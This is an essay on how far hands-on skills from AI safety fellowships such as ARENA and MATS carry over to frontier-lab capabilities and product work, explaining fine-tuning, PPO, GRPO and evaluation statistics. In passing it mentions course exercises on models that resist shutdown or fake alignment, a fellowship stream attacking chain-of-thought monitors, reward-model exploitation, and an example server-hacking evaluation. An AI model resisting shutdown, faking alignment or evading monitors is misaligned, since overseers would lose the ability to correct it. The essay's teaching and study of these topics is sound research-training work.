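# How far skills taught in AI safety fellowships carry over to capabilities and product work

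## What the programmes teach, and three meanings of transfer

AI safety fellowships are funded programmes, lasting from a few weeks to several months, that train people for research and engineering meant to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Some are bootcamps with a fixed syllabus, while others place each fellow with an experienced researcher for a project. In most of the technical programmes, fellows write and run code to train real models further, measure what they do, or examine the numbers inside them.

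Engineers do much the same work at the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their aim may be to make a model able to do more (capabilities work) or to turn it into something customers use (product work). This raises the worry that money given to the fellowships for safety may be training staff for the race that the donors fear.

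### Language models and post-training

A language model is a program that takes in text and gives a probability to every token, meaning a word or piece of a word, that might come next. It is a neural network, nearly always of a design called the transformer, with a very large number of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, developers run the network over an enormous body of text. At each step, an algorithm compares the prediction with the token that actually came next and shifts every weight slightly to make that token more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it is awkward to use because it may continue a question with another question.

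Post-training comes after this stage and shapes the model's behaviour and skills. Developers can fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. They can also use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces answers, each answer receives a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a second model trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. RL can train a model to refuse to help with a weapon or to get better at mathematics, depending on which answers score highly.

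### Courses and mentored projects

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a four- or five-week course for about 30 people at a time. It takes place at the London Initiative for Safe AI, an office that several safety organisations share. In the call for its seventh cohort, ARENA offered housing, meals and travel but no stipend, and described days of pair programming, in which two participants work through coding exercises together. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025) records a grant of about $1 million for training in machine learning engineering. The grant's stated purpose is for participants to contribute to alignment in technical roles.

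MATS works more like the start of a doctorate. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes a cohort of 120 fellows and 100 mentors, its largest at the time, based in Berkeley and London. Fellows do full-time research for 10 to 12 weeks, and the promising ones can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. They share workshops and seminars but have no common syllabus. What a fellow learns depends on their "stream", a group of projects under one or more mentors, and streams vary widely. One has fellows attack and defend systems that monitor a model's written reasoning, and requires solid Python skills. Another studies agent foundations, which here means the mathematics and philosophy of when people can justifiably trust an AI system. That stream's mentor rates applicants roughly by "philosophical skill times mathematical skill".

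By December 2026 MATS had sorted its streams into seven tracks, including Empirical, Theory, and Policy & Governance. Applicants to the Empirical track may have to take a coding assessment lasting three to five hours, while Theory applicants go straight to choosing streams. Fellows in summer 2027 will receive a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 worth of computing.

MATS gets most of its money from the same source as ARENA. Its *Financial Transparency* lists about $20.9 million in cash gifts for 2025, of which Coefficient Giving and the foundation Good Ventures gave about $20 million. The labs contribute far less, and in kind. OpenAI gave product access worth an estimated $120,000 in 2026, and Google gave credits worth about $100,000 in 2025.

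Anthropic, a frontier lab, funds the Anthropic Fellows programme and provides its mentors. The programme began as six months of full-time safety research alongside Anthropic staff, though fellows were not formally employed. Anthropic wanted every fellow to finish as first or joint first author of a paper. By Anthropic's count, the programme had more than 200 fellows between early 2025 and autumn 2026, and over 65% of them had published work from the fellowship. Fellows work on questions Anthropic considers a priority for safety, in areas from interpretability (the study of what a model's internal numbers represent and compute) to AI security.

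LASR Labs, Pivotal and SPAR also organise supervised research projects. LASR Labs and Pivotal have run programmes from the same London building as ARENA. Some ARENA graduates go on to one of those two or to MATS, which makes it hard to credit any one programme with the skills they end up with.

### ARENA 8.0, week by week

ARENA's eighth cohort met from 25 May to 26 June 2026. Its timetable gives a concrete idea of what "hands-on" means.

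- **25–29 May, neural network fundamentals (optional).** Participants practised PyTorch, the software library in which most researchers write neural networks, and studied the algorithm that adjusts the weights.
- **1–5 June, transformers and interpretability.** They built a transformer, then replicated published findings about which internal parts of a model produce a given behaviour.
- **8–12 June, reinforcement learning.** They wrote two standard RL algorithms, DQN and PPO, and went on to RLHF, RLVR and the fine-tuning of language models.
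- **15–19 June, evaluations.** An evaluation is a set of tasks with a scoring rule that measures what a model can do or tends to do. Participants designed some, used models to generate the questions, and built agents, which are models set up to take actions with software tools.
- **22–26 June, capstone projects.** Each participant carried out a short research project, between careers talks from MATS and Apollo Research, a safety organisation.

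According to ARENA, 571 people applied, 27 started and 26 finished. Twelve of the 26 held or were working towards doctorates, and eight came from AI safety jobs or other fellowships. All had passed a coding test and an interview. The organisers acknowledge "teaching skills applicable to both" AI safety and general AI development, so they rely on selection, and their first criterion was how likely an applicant was to pursue safety instead of general development.

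Participants rated their own competence out of 10 before the course and again on its last day. ARENA's January–February 2026 cohort answered similar questions, and the two groups' averages look alike.

| Skill | ARENA 8.0, before | ARENA 8.0, after | ARENA 7.0, before | ARENA 7.0, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 4.3 | 7.0 | 4.9 | 7.4 |
| Interpretability | 3.7 | 6.3 or 6.4 | 3.7 | 7.0 |
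| Reinforcement learning | 3.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Evaluations | 3.7 | 7.3 | 4.5 | 7.9 |

Scores rose more on questions about particular tasks. In the 2026 summer cohort, average confidence in building a PPO agent rose from 2.9 to 7.6, and in designing and building a language model agent from 4.5 to 8.3.

These numbers are good evidence that participants left feeling able to do things they had not felt able to do before. They are weaker evidence of ability, since participants rated their own confidence and were not tested. A person's sense of what a "6" means can also shift as they learn how much there is to know. To check for this, ARENA asked participants afterwards how accurately they had rated themselves at the start. Most of the summer cohort thought their ratings had been about right, a sizeable minority thought they had been too low, and two thought they had been too high. The table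 overstates the gain for anyone whose starting rating was too low.

The survey also lacks a control group. People keen enough to apply for a five-week course might well have spent those weeks studying anyway, and nobody surveyed the applicants who narrowly missed a place. With more than 500 unsuccessful applicants, that comparison would be fairly easy to make. The nearest substitute is the participants' own guess at how long they would have needed to learn the material alone, which averaged 9.6 weeks. RL accounted for 3.3 of those weeks and evaluations for only 1.3. On those figures, the course roughly halves the time a determined person needs, but saves hardly any time on evaluations. One participant thought the time estimate missed the point, because the main benefit was the structure and motivation for the learning "to actually happen". If many others also needed that structure and motivation,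 the course adds more trained people than the time estimates suggest.

The evidence still supports the modest conclusion that ARENA teaches hands-on skills. A good mood is unlikely to explain a rise of nearly five points on PPO after a week that included writing it. When ARENA asked participants what they had gained most from the course, machine learning skills and knowledge came up 18 times in 26 answers, ahead of personal connections at 12.

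It is less clear how closely those skills match a lab's needs. The exercises supply many of the settings that a working engineer would have to find by trial and error, and they give little practice in collecting and cleaning data. In *How to work through the ARENA program on your own*, a graduate of an earlier cohort advised readers to skip the section on training across several machines, partly because a single graphics processor was enough for the rest of the course. ARENA teaches what a training loop does but gives no practice in keeping one running on the many thousands of processors that frontier labs use.

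### How much of the course is about alignment

The same graduate's more basic complaint, written before a June 2025 application deadline, was that a course with "alignment" in its name had "almost no content on how to align AI systems". The exception was the stage of RLHF in which an algorithm adjusts the model to raise its score. The course had nothing on scalable oversight (supervising models on tasks too hard for people to check unaided) or AI control (using a model safely even if it is working against its overseers). A commenter replied that people were expected to learn about alignment in introductory courses and then come to ARENA for the skills.

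If that reply is right, the old syllabus was close to a general course in machine learning engineering, and safety entered mainly through the choice of participants and examples. ARENA has since changed it. Callum McDougall, the organisation's founder, wrote a chapter called Alignment Science, which *New ARENA material* announced in early 2026. It has five sets of exercises, each with a day or two of work:

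- Emergent misalignment: models that become broadly harmful after narrow fine-tuning.
- The science of misalignment: experiments on models that resist shutdown or pretend to share their trainers' aims, with tests for duller explanations such as plain confusion.
- Reasoning models: which steps in a model's written reasoning actually affect its answer.
- Model psychology: directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to personas, and ways to push the model along them.
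- Investigator agents: a small version of Petri, a tool in which one model questions another to draw out bad behaviour.

So the course now has a lot of material on how alignment fails and how a researcher would find out. But the chapter had no week of its own in the summer 2026 timetable, and participants were still asking for material on scalable oversight, although ARENA had added some on control by then.

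The practical work has changed much less than the subject matter. In the emergent misalignment exercises, participants work with models fine-tuned by LoRA, a method that needs little compute because it trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. They also write autoraters, which are instructions that have one model grade another's answers. In the investigator exercises they use Inspect, an open-source evaluation library from the UK's AI Security Institute. A company tuning a customer service model could use all of these techniques. More alignment in the syllabus may well affect what graduates care about and which problems they recognise, but it does not make their skills less useful to a lab.

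### Skill transfer, movement and net effect

People who say that safety training "transfers" to capabilities can mean three things. *Skill transfer* means that a skill learned for safety work is useful in capabilities or product work with little retraining. *Movement* means that a person trained for safety work takes a capabilities or product job. The *net effect* of a programme is how it changes both safety and the pace of AI progress, compared with what would have happened without it.

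Suppose an engineer learns to write PPO at a bootcamp and then joins the UK AI Security Institute, as some ARENA alumni have. There is skill transfer, because a lab could have used the skill, but no movement. If the engineer joins a lab's post-training team instead, there is movement. But it has almost no net effect if the team had an equally good candidate who would have started the same week, and the engineer had planned to work at a lab before hearing of the bootcamp. The lab is then about as fast as it would have been anyway, and safety work hasn't lost anyone who would otherwise have joined it.

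The result is different if the engineer would otherwise have stayed in safety. Safety has then lost a worker, even though the lab gained nothing over hiring its second candidate. If good candidates are scarce, the lab gains as well. A count of alumni at frontier labs does not distinguish these cases, and it will include some people who do safety work there.

Safety research can also speed up AI progress when nobody changes jobs, and RLHF is the usual example. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast interview, MATS co-director Ryan Kidd said that "all safety work is capabilities work". He compared AI to a plane that safety researchers meant RLHF to help steer. Once the plane would land where people wanted, they had a reason to board it and to want a faster engine. RLHF turned models that only continued text into ones that followed instructions,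 which helped bring about ChatGPT and the rush of investment after it.

Even for RLHF, the net effect is uncertain. Kidd thought that the idea was already circulating and that others would soon have developed it if Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and their colleagues had not. Kidd was split 50–50 on whether RLHF sped up capabilities unnecessarily. If the best-known case in the field is this uncertain, the effect of one bootcamp graduate's career should be harder still to estimate. RLHF also spread through published research, whereas training has its effect through people and the jobs they take, so the case lends only indirect support to a complaint about training.

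### The argument in five premises

The case against hands-on fellowships, as a subsidy to the work they are supposed to counterbalance, needs all of the following to be true.

1. The programmes teach hands-on skills.
2. Frontier labs value those skills for capabilities and product work.
3. Alumni move into that work.
4. The movement matters: it speeds up AI progress, or drains safety of people, enough to outweigh a good part of what the programmes do for safety.
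5. Another curriculum, built on conceptual research (argument, definition and mathematics) or on independent research (whose agenda and funding do not come from a frontier lab), would avoid this at an acceptable cost.

The first two premises together amount to skill transfer, the third is movement, and the fourth concerns the net effect. Evidence for an early premise does little to support a later one. For example, proof that every ARENA exercise has a commercial use would not show where the graduates go.

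Premise 1 holds for ARENA and for much of MATS and the Anthropic programme. Fellows who do theoretical work, such as spending the summer proving theorems about trust, are an exception, and MATS has a track for theory. ARENA's own selection criterion supports part of premise 2. But a skill can be applicable without employers valuing it, and a lab with plenty of experienced applicants may not care much about five weeks of exercises.

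Premise 5 combines two claims. The first concerns how much useful safety work would go undone if fewer people learned to run experiments. The second is that the current curriculum causes people to move into capabilities work, since a new curriculum can only reduce that movement if the old one was producing it. If people take capabilities jobs because of salaries, or because they were always inclined to, then teaching them decision theory instead might leave them working for the same employers with slightly less preparation.

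## Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Skill transfer is easiest to show for methods that change a model's weights. ARENA's syllabus for early 2026 went from basic policy gradients through PPO and RLHF to "LoRA and GRPO". AI companies use these methods, or methods closely derived from them, in post-training.

### Supervised fine-tuning and LoRA

The simplest of the methods is supervised fine-tuning, where the examples are prompts with good answers. Training makes those answers more probable by lowering a quantity called the loss:

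$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $N$ for the number of examples, and $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ for the probability that the model gives answer $y_i$ to prompt $x_i$. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so the code adds up the logarithms of the token probabilities. PyTorch then computes the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each weight increased very slightly. An optimiser moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

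Updating every weight takes a lot of memory, because the usual optimisers keep two running averages for each number they train. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this cost. Take a single weight matrix $W$ with 4096 rows and 4096 columns, which makes 16,777,216 numbers. LoRA leaves $W$ alone and adds a correction:

$$W' = W + UV$$

$U$ has 4096 rows and 16 columns, and $V$ has 16 rows and 4096 columns. Their product is the same size as $W$, but training changes only the 4096 × 16 + 16 × 4096 = 131,072 numbers in $U$ and $V$, less than 0.8% as many as in $W$. Because the rank is 16, $UV$ can shift the layer's output in at most 16 independent directions, whatever the input. That is often enough for a narrow change, such as a tone of voice or a habit of refusing. LoRA saves more memory than computation because the whole model still has to run on every example. It also suits product work,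 since a company can store one large model and a small add-on for each customer.

### Policy gradients and PPO

Supervised fine-tuning needs an answer to copy, while reinforcement learning needs only a way to score whatever the model produces. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook that is free to read online, starts from one expression that underlies the whole family of methods. Written for a complete answer, it is:

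$$\Delta\theta \propto A \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

$\Delta\theta$ is the change to the weights, and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction of change that makes answer $y$ to prompt $x$ more probable. $A$ is the advantage, which measures how much better the answer was than the model's usual answer to that prompt. The update makes the answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

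The raw score could replace $A$, but training would be much noisier. If every answer scores between 7 and 9, each update strongly raises the probability of the sampled answer, and the difference between good and bad answers shows only after a great many samples. Subtracting an average score first removes much of this noise without changing the expected update.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) deals with a practical problem. Generating answers is slow, so engineers like to take several training steps (Lambert gives one to four) on each batch. After the first step, though, the model in training is no longer quite the model that wrote the answers. PPO measures the gap, token by token, with a ratio:

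$$\rho_t = \frac{p_t(\theta)}{p_t(\theta_{\text{old}})}$$

$p_t(\theta)$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to the token at position $t$, after reading the prompt and all the tokens before that position. $\theta_{\text{old}}$ is the set of weights that produced the batch. Training then raises this objective:

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\ \bar{\rho}_t A_t\right), \qquad \bar{\rho}_t = \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)$$

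$T$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $A_t$ is the advantage of the token at position $t$. The constant $\varepsilon$ is small, often 0.2. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearer limit.

Suppose the old model gave a token a probability of 0.10 and the token's advantage is positive. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, training can raise the probability to 0.12. Beyond that the objective is flat, so the token has no further influence until the next batch. If the advantage is negative, training can lower the probability to 0.08. Because the objective takes the smaller of the clipped and unclipped terms, a token with a positive advantage whose probability has fallen to 0.07 still gets its full correction.

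PPO also needs an estimate of $A_t$ for every token. It gets this from a value model, a second network that learns to predict the final score from the text so far. For language models, the value model is usually another copy of the same large network.

### RLHF

The model that supplies the score in RLHF, called the reward model, only imitates human judgement. A language model that trains against it for long enough can find odd text that the reward model overrates. The usual protection is to charge the model for moving away from where it started:

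$$R(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)$$

$R$ is the reward that training maximises, and $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the score from the reward model, whose weights are $\phi$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the language model from before RL began. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over answers that the current model $\pi_\theta$ writes to the prompt. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to answers, and it grows as those probabilities diverge. The constant $\beta$ sets how much this divergence reduces the reward.

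In code, the engineer uses the sampled answers to estimate the divergence. If an answer is 7.4 times as probable as it was under the frozen copy, the difference in log probability is about 2. With $\beta$ at 0.05, this lowers the answer's reward by 0.1 points.

A full RLHF run with PPO involves four large networks: the model in training, its frozen copy, the reward model and the value model. ARENA participants worked mainly on updating the model in training. *How to work through the ARENA program on your own*, which a graduate wrote in 2025, says that the RLHF day consisted of PPO with a KL penalty, and that only the bonus exercises covered training a reward model on human preferences. The core exercises thus taught the more generally useful half of RLHF, since PPO works with any score.

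### GRPO and verifiable rewards

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in work on mathematical reasoning, does away with the value model. The language model writes a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage comes from comparing it with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

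$r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the group's rewards are. Every token in answer $i$ gets the same advantage, which goes into PPO's clipped objective. The standard version subtracts the KL penalty from that objective instead of from the reward.

Take four answers with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1. Their mean is 0.5, and each lies 0.5 from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. The advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. (Some software divides by $G-1$ when it computes the standard deviation, which gives ±0.87 and makes little practical difference.)

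If only one of the four answers is right, its advantage is +1.73 and the other three get −0.58 each. If all four are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Anyone who uses GRPO therefore needs problems that the model solves only some of the time. Some researchers don't divide by the standard deviation, because doing so gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Lambert points out that leaving it out weakens the signal from hard questions where only one sample finds the answer.

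GRPO works well with verifiable rewards. In a typical example from *Lecture 5* of the course that accompanies Lambert's textbook, the model must write a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number. The checker tests whether the tenth is 55, and an answer that passes earns a reward of 1.

### Swapping the reward

With GRPO, one round of training looks like this:

1. The model writes four answers to a prompt.
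2. A scoring function gives each answer a number.
3. The code turns the four numbers into advantages.
4. The optimiser takes a few steps on the clipped objective.
5. The loop returns to step 1 with a new prompt.

A fellow might use the loop to train a model to refuse dangerous requests. The prompt asks for help making a poison, and the scoring function is a classifier that rates harmlessness from 0 to 1. A year later, the same person might work on coding ability at a lab. The prompt now asks for software, and the scoring function runs unit tests, which are small automatic checks that code works as intended.

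| Answer | Harmlessness score | Advantage | Unit-test score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | +1 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 0.9 | +1 | 1 | +1 |

The harmlessness scores have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so the optimiser receives the same four advantages as it does from the test results. Only the prompts and the function in step 2 differ, and the code for the other steps can stay the same. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, describes the change from RLHF to verifiable rewards as "Same RL loop, different reward source". Software libraries have long worked this way. In Weights & Biases' *Implementing RLHF*, a guide to an older library called trlX, the user starts by supplying a reward function and the library handles the rest.

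In practice, an engineer would also need a sandbox to run the model's code, and would often set the penalty $\beta$ to zero because tests are harder to exploit than a reward model. Writing tests that capture good work is a separate skill, but the engineer would still need little retraining. The swap works just as well in reverse, so an engineer from a lab's coding team could start training models to refuse dangerous requests within days.

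### From a small model to a lab's training run

A bootcamp graduate would still have plenty to learn before running this loop at a lab. ARENA participants build GPT-2 from scratch, and its smallest version has about 124 million weights. MAI-Thinking-1, which Microsoft AI (2026) described in June, has a trillion, roughly 8,000 times as many, and uses 35 billion of them for any one token. At two bytes each, the trillion weights fill two terabytes, far more than one graphics processor can hold. Engineers have to split such a model across many machines, keep the parts synchronized and recover when a machine fails. Microsoft AI presents its RL infrastructure and training recipe as main reasons the model kept improving over long runs.

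Scale also changes the algorithms. Large RL systems often use one program to generate answers and another to train, and the weights in the first can lag behind those in the second. Even with identical weights, the two programs may compute slightly different probabilities. These errors build up over long tasks. Lambert, who worked on TMax, a recipe for training agents that operate a computer's command line, reports no instability in runs with fewer than five model turns and growing instability in runs with more than ten.

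By 2026 Lambert saw this mismatch as the main reason agent training fails, and drift from the original model had become a lesser concern. Chinese developers dropped the KL penalty for GLM-5 and Kimi K3. A participant who learned RLHF as PPO with a KL penalty has therefore practised a component that some leading recipes no longer include, on models too small to have the mismatch problem. An understanding of PPO carries over better than the recipe. For example, some of the new fixes ignore any token whose probability differs too much between the two programs, which should be a familiar idea to anyone who has worked with PPO's ratio.

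Lambert calls data the largest factor in whether RLHF succeeds, but ARENA's exercises barely cover it. In *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, a former teaching assistant on the course observed that the exercises also come with ready-made tests, so participants find out at once when they have made a mistake. At work they often wouldn't. Lambert considers silent bugs the hardest in RL code. If a mask hides the wrong tokens, for example, the program still runs and the model still trains, but badly. Exercises can also ignore some demands of product work, where the finished model has to answer quickly and cheaply, and new training must not spoil behaviour that customers already rely on.

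Because of these gaps, graduates probably take longer to become useful, but the course still helps them. A new employee normally joins a team that already has a training system, and may spend the first months changing rewards, prompts and settings. That work is much closer to what ARENA teaches than building a lab's training system alone, which these gaps would prevent a graduate from doing.

### ARENA's former unit on training at scale

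ARENA once taught some of the missing engineering. Its second cohort, in summer 2023, spent four days on training at scale. According to ARENA's outline, participants compressed a model's weights into 8-bit whole numbers to make it run faster, wrote training loops that spread across several processors, and tried the Accelerate and DeepSpeed libraries. The summer 2026 timetable has no such unit.

The organisers explained at the time why they were breaking up the chapter. O'Rourke and McDougall reported in *ARENA 2.0* that participants gave its material a median of 5 out of 10 for structure, compared with 9 for the chapter on transformers and interpretability. Those who had come to learn about training at scale felt they had learned only a little. They wanted to build things from first principles, but the exercises relied on libraries that hid the details. O'Rourke and McDougall also thought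 the chapter had been tested less with users than earlier ones, and they planned to move its most important parts into other chapters. In 2025 the introductory week still had a section on distributed training, which the self-study guide describes as poorly explained.

O'Rourke and McDougall had two reasons for holding back new material on adversarial attacks, evaluations and scalable oversight. They worried about helping capabilities research, and they wanted more help from experts. They did not raise the first worry about training at scale, so the loss of the chapter on that subject is no evidence that ARENA was trying to make its graduates less useful to labs.

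The change may still have had that effect. Participants in 2023 agreed fairly strongly (8 out of 10) that they could not have learned training at scale without the course.

### How scarce the skill is

Teaching material on the algorithms is easy to find. Besides Lambert's textbook and lectures, Calvin University's class handout *Training from Rollouts* (2026) introduces PPO, RLHF, RLVR and GRPO. Raschka's *Book companion hub* links to code for training reasoning models with verifiable rewards. Job applicants can revise the same topics from a 2026 blog post, *What I Learned from RL and Agentic RL Interview Questions*. ARENA also publishes its exercises for free, and says it does so because it has far more applicants than places.

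The methods also don't take very long to learn. Participants in ARENA's January–February 2026 cohort guessed they would have needed 3.0 weeks to reach the same level in RL alone, close to the later cohort's estimate. ARBOx, a two-week version of the course, has included just two days of RL. The former teaching assistant thought ARBOx kept most of ARENA's value.

A member of ARENA's staff, replying to the proposal, said that people generally struggle to work through the free exercises by themselves. There must be far fewer people who have written and debugged a PPO loop than people who could look one up, and a bootcamp adds to the first group.

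The former teaching assistant said that ARENA takes only about 75 people a year in person, whereas its exercise site had already had more than 2,800 visitors when O'Rourke and McDougall wrote their report. ARENA selects participants for their commitment to safety but has no such control over who reads the site. The website may therefore be a greater concern than the classroom for anyone who fears that the course aids capabilities work. Taking it down would achieve little, though, because textbooks and universities offer the same algorithms.

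Experience with very large training runs is harder to get because it requires hardware that few organisations own. Free courses cannot provide it, and ARENA has barely tried to since 2023. In RL, the fellowships therefore mostly teach lab engineering skills that are already common.

AI agents are making the ability to write this code even more common. In 2025 a reader of the self-study guide recommended leaving routine code, such as loss logging, to a language model. The former teaching assistant described everyday safety research as coding with such models. Workflows for coding with agents were among the additions that ARENA's summer 2026 participants requested most often. A standard PPO exercise is nearly ideal for an agent because it is short and well documented and comes with tests.

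People still have to notice when a run has gone wrong without any error message. One sign, according to Lambert, is a very large KL divergence, which usually means a bug or a broken model. Someone who has written the training loop by hand may see sooner what the curve means and where to look, which is a good reason to keep teaching people to write one. But ARENA's surveys don't show whether participants could find the mistake in a PPO agent that an AI had built for them.

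## Evaluation engineering

RL runs and evaluations both need tasks and a scoring function. People who learn to build safety evaluations are therefore learning to make something that labs also buy for training. Product teams need much the same thing to check that an update has not made their software worse.

In summer 2026, only one of ARENA's 26 participants chose the evaluations week as their favourite part of the course. Participants commonly complained that the exercises gave less immediate feedback than earlier ones. Evaluation engineering jobs have the same drawback, because a badly designed test still produces a score.

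### From a threat model to a scored task

A team might worry that criminals could use a model to break into small companies' servers. This scenario is a threat model, a realistic account of how a model's abilities or tendencies could lead to harm. The team has to turn it into something measurable, such as how often an agent working alone can break into a machine with a known weakness.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, while an alignment evaluation measures what it tends to do, such as whether it breaks into machines it wasn't asked to access. arena-in-12-weeks' *Designing language model evaluations*, an unofficial companion to ARENA's exercises, teaches this distinction and has learners write a plan before they build a dataset.

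With Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute library that ARENA uses, a short piece of Python can define the hacking evaluation:

```python
Task(
    dataset=json_dataset("servers.json"),
    solver=react(tools=[bash(), python()]),
    scorer=includes(),
    sandbox="docker",
    message_limit=30,
)
```

Each challenge in the dataset has a prompt, files that set up the machine, and a target, which here is a secret string (the "flag") hidden on that machine.

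The solver produces an answer. For a quiz, it can be a single call to the model. Here it is an agent scaffold, the software that lets a model run a command, read the result and decide what to do next. The commands run in the sandbox, a sealed-off container, and the message limit keeps a stuck agent from running indefinitely.

In a capture-the-flag task, the scorer can check whether the submission contains the flag. Most tasks are harder to mark. The documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* gives the example of an algebra problem where the right answer may be 2x+3 but the model writes 3+2x, so the scorer uses a model to judge whether the two are equivalent. By default, Inspect uses the model under test as the grader, so a careful engineer would normally choose a different model and compare its marks with a person's on a sample of answers.

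The engineer also has to read the logs, because an agent may fail when a tool is broken or the message limit is too tight, and the score alone does not distinguish these failures from a lack of ability.

### The error in a score

Suppose the agent finds the flag in 70 of 100 challenges. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating the tasks as a random sample from a much larger set that the team could have written. The standard error is then:

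$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{100}} \approx 0.046$$

The standard error of a pass rate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the fraction of tasks passed and $n$ is the number of tasks. If a model passes 70 of 100 tasks, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 61% to 79%. Inspect can print the standard error beside the score.

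The formula assumes that the tasks are independent. If the 100 challenges were really 20 machines with five flags each, an agent that couldn't get into one machine would fail all five of its tasks. Miller measured the effect on DROP, a reading test in which many questions share a passage, and found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by assuming independence. Such mistakes are common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

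Comparing two models takes far more tasks than most people expect. The number is:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, V}{\delta^2}$$

$\delta$ is the difference the team wants to detect, and $V$ is the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on a single task. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size $\delta$.

Suppose one model's true pass rate is 70% and the other's is 75%. If each model gets its own set of tasks, $V$ is 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.3975, and each model needs about 1,250 tasks. If both attempt the same tasks, $V$ is smaller, because some tasks are hard for both models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) analysed more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, with shared tasks, $V$ is usually close to $p(1-p)$ for one model alone. Here that is 0.21, so about 660 shared tasks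 are enough. On the same assumption, 100 shared tasks can reliably detect only gaps of about 13 points or more.

Repeating each task reduces the number of tasks needed further, since a model may pass a task once and fail it the next time. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, Wang found that the standard error from the choice of questions was less than half of the standard error from variation in a model's answers to the same question, so no more than about a fifth of $V$ came from the questions. If the share is exactly a fifth and a model attempts each task four times, $V$ falls to 0.042 + 0.168/4 = 0.084, and 264 tasks are enough. Each model then makes 1,056 attempts instead of 660, which is worthwhile if a task costs more to write than to run.

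Some of ARENA's participants asked for more guidance on baselines and statistical significance, so they may not have left with a firm grasp of either. Software such as *evalci* (2026), a Python library of standard methods for comparing evaluations, can help, but they would still need to know that five flags on one machine are not five independent tasks.

### Regression tests for products

A regression test checks that a change has not broken something that used to work. An engineer could turn the hacking evaluation into a regression test for a customer service agent by replacing the challenges with past refund requests and the command line with access to a copy of the order system. A new scorer would check whether the right customer got the right amount. The agent loop, logs and statistics could stay the same. The licence lets anyone modify and sell the software, as TechRepublic's *U.K.’s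 AI Safety Institute Launches Open-Source Testing Platform* explained. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect Evals*, a collection of ready-made tests, already includes GDPval, which measures performance on economically valuable work, alongside tests for sycophancy.

The product team has to add a routine for running and maintaining the test. Anthropic's training material for coding agents recommends running the test suite on a schedule and after every change to the agent's instructions, and having someone review any change that lowers the pass rate. After each failure in live use, the team responsible writes a new test and keeps it in the suite.

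With the same split between question noise and answer noise, the score gap between two runs of an unchanged agent on 100 tasks would have a standard deviation of about 4 points. A rule that blocked every change followed by a drop of 3 points or more would therefore block a harmless change about a quarter of the time.

Some evidence suggests that product teams lack these skills. The announcement of Anthropic's July 2026 online session, *Evals for AI Agents*, claimed that most teams shipping agents can't tell whether a new model improves their product. In a survey for LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, 89% of organisations had some way to observe what their agents were doing, but only 52.4% ran offline evaluations, meaning tests on a fixed set of cases. Both companies sell to these teams, so neither is a neutral source.

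Evaluation seems to be another skill that ordinary engineers learn at many companies, so the gap does not necessarily create jobs for specialists. The team behind Bolt, an AI tool that builds apps, made its evaluation system in three months, according to Anthropic, and the product team at the video editor Descript wrote the grading criteria itself.

### From evaluation to RL environment

An evaluation becomes an RL environment when its score is used as the reward. In the hacking example, the model would get a reward of 1 for finding the flag and 0 for failing.

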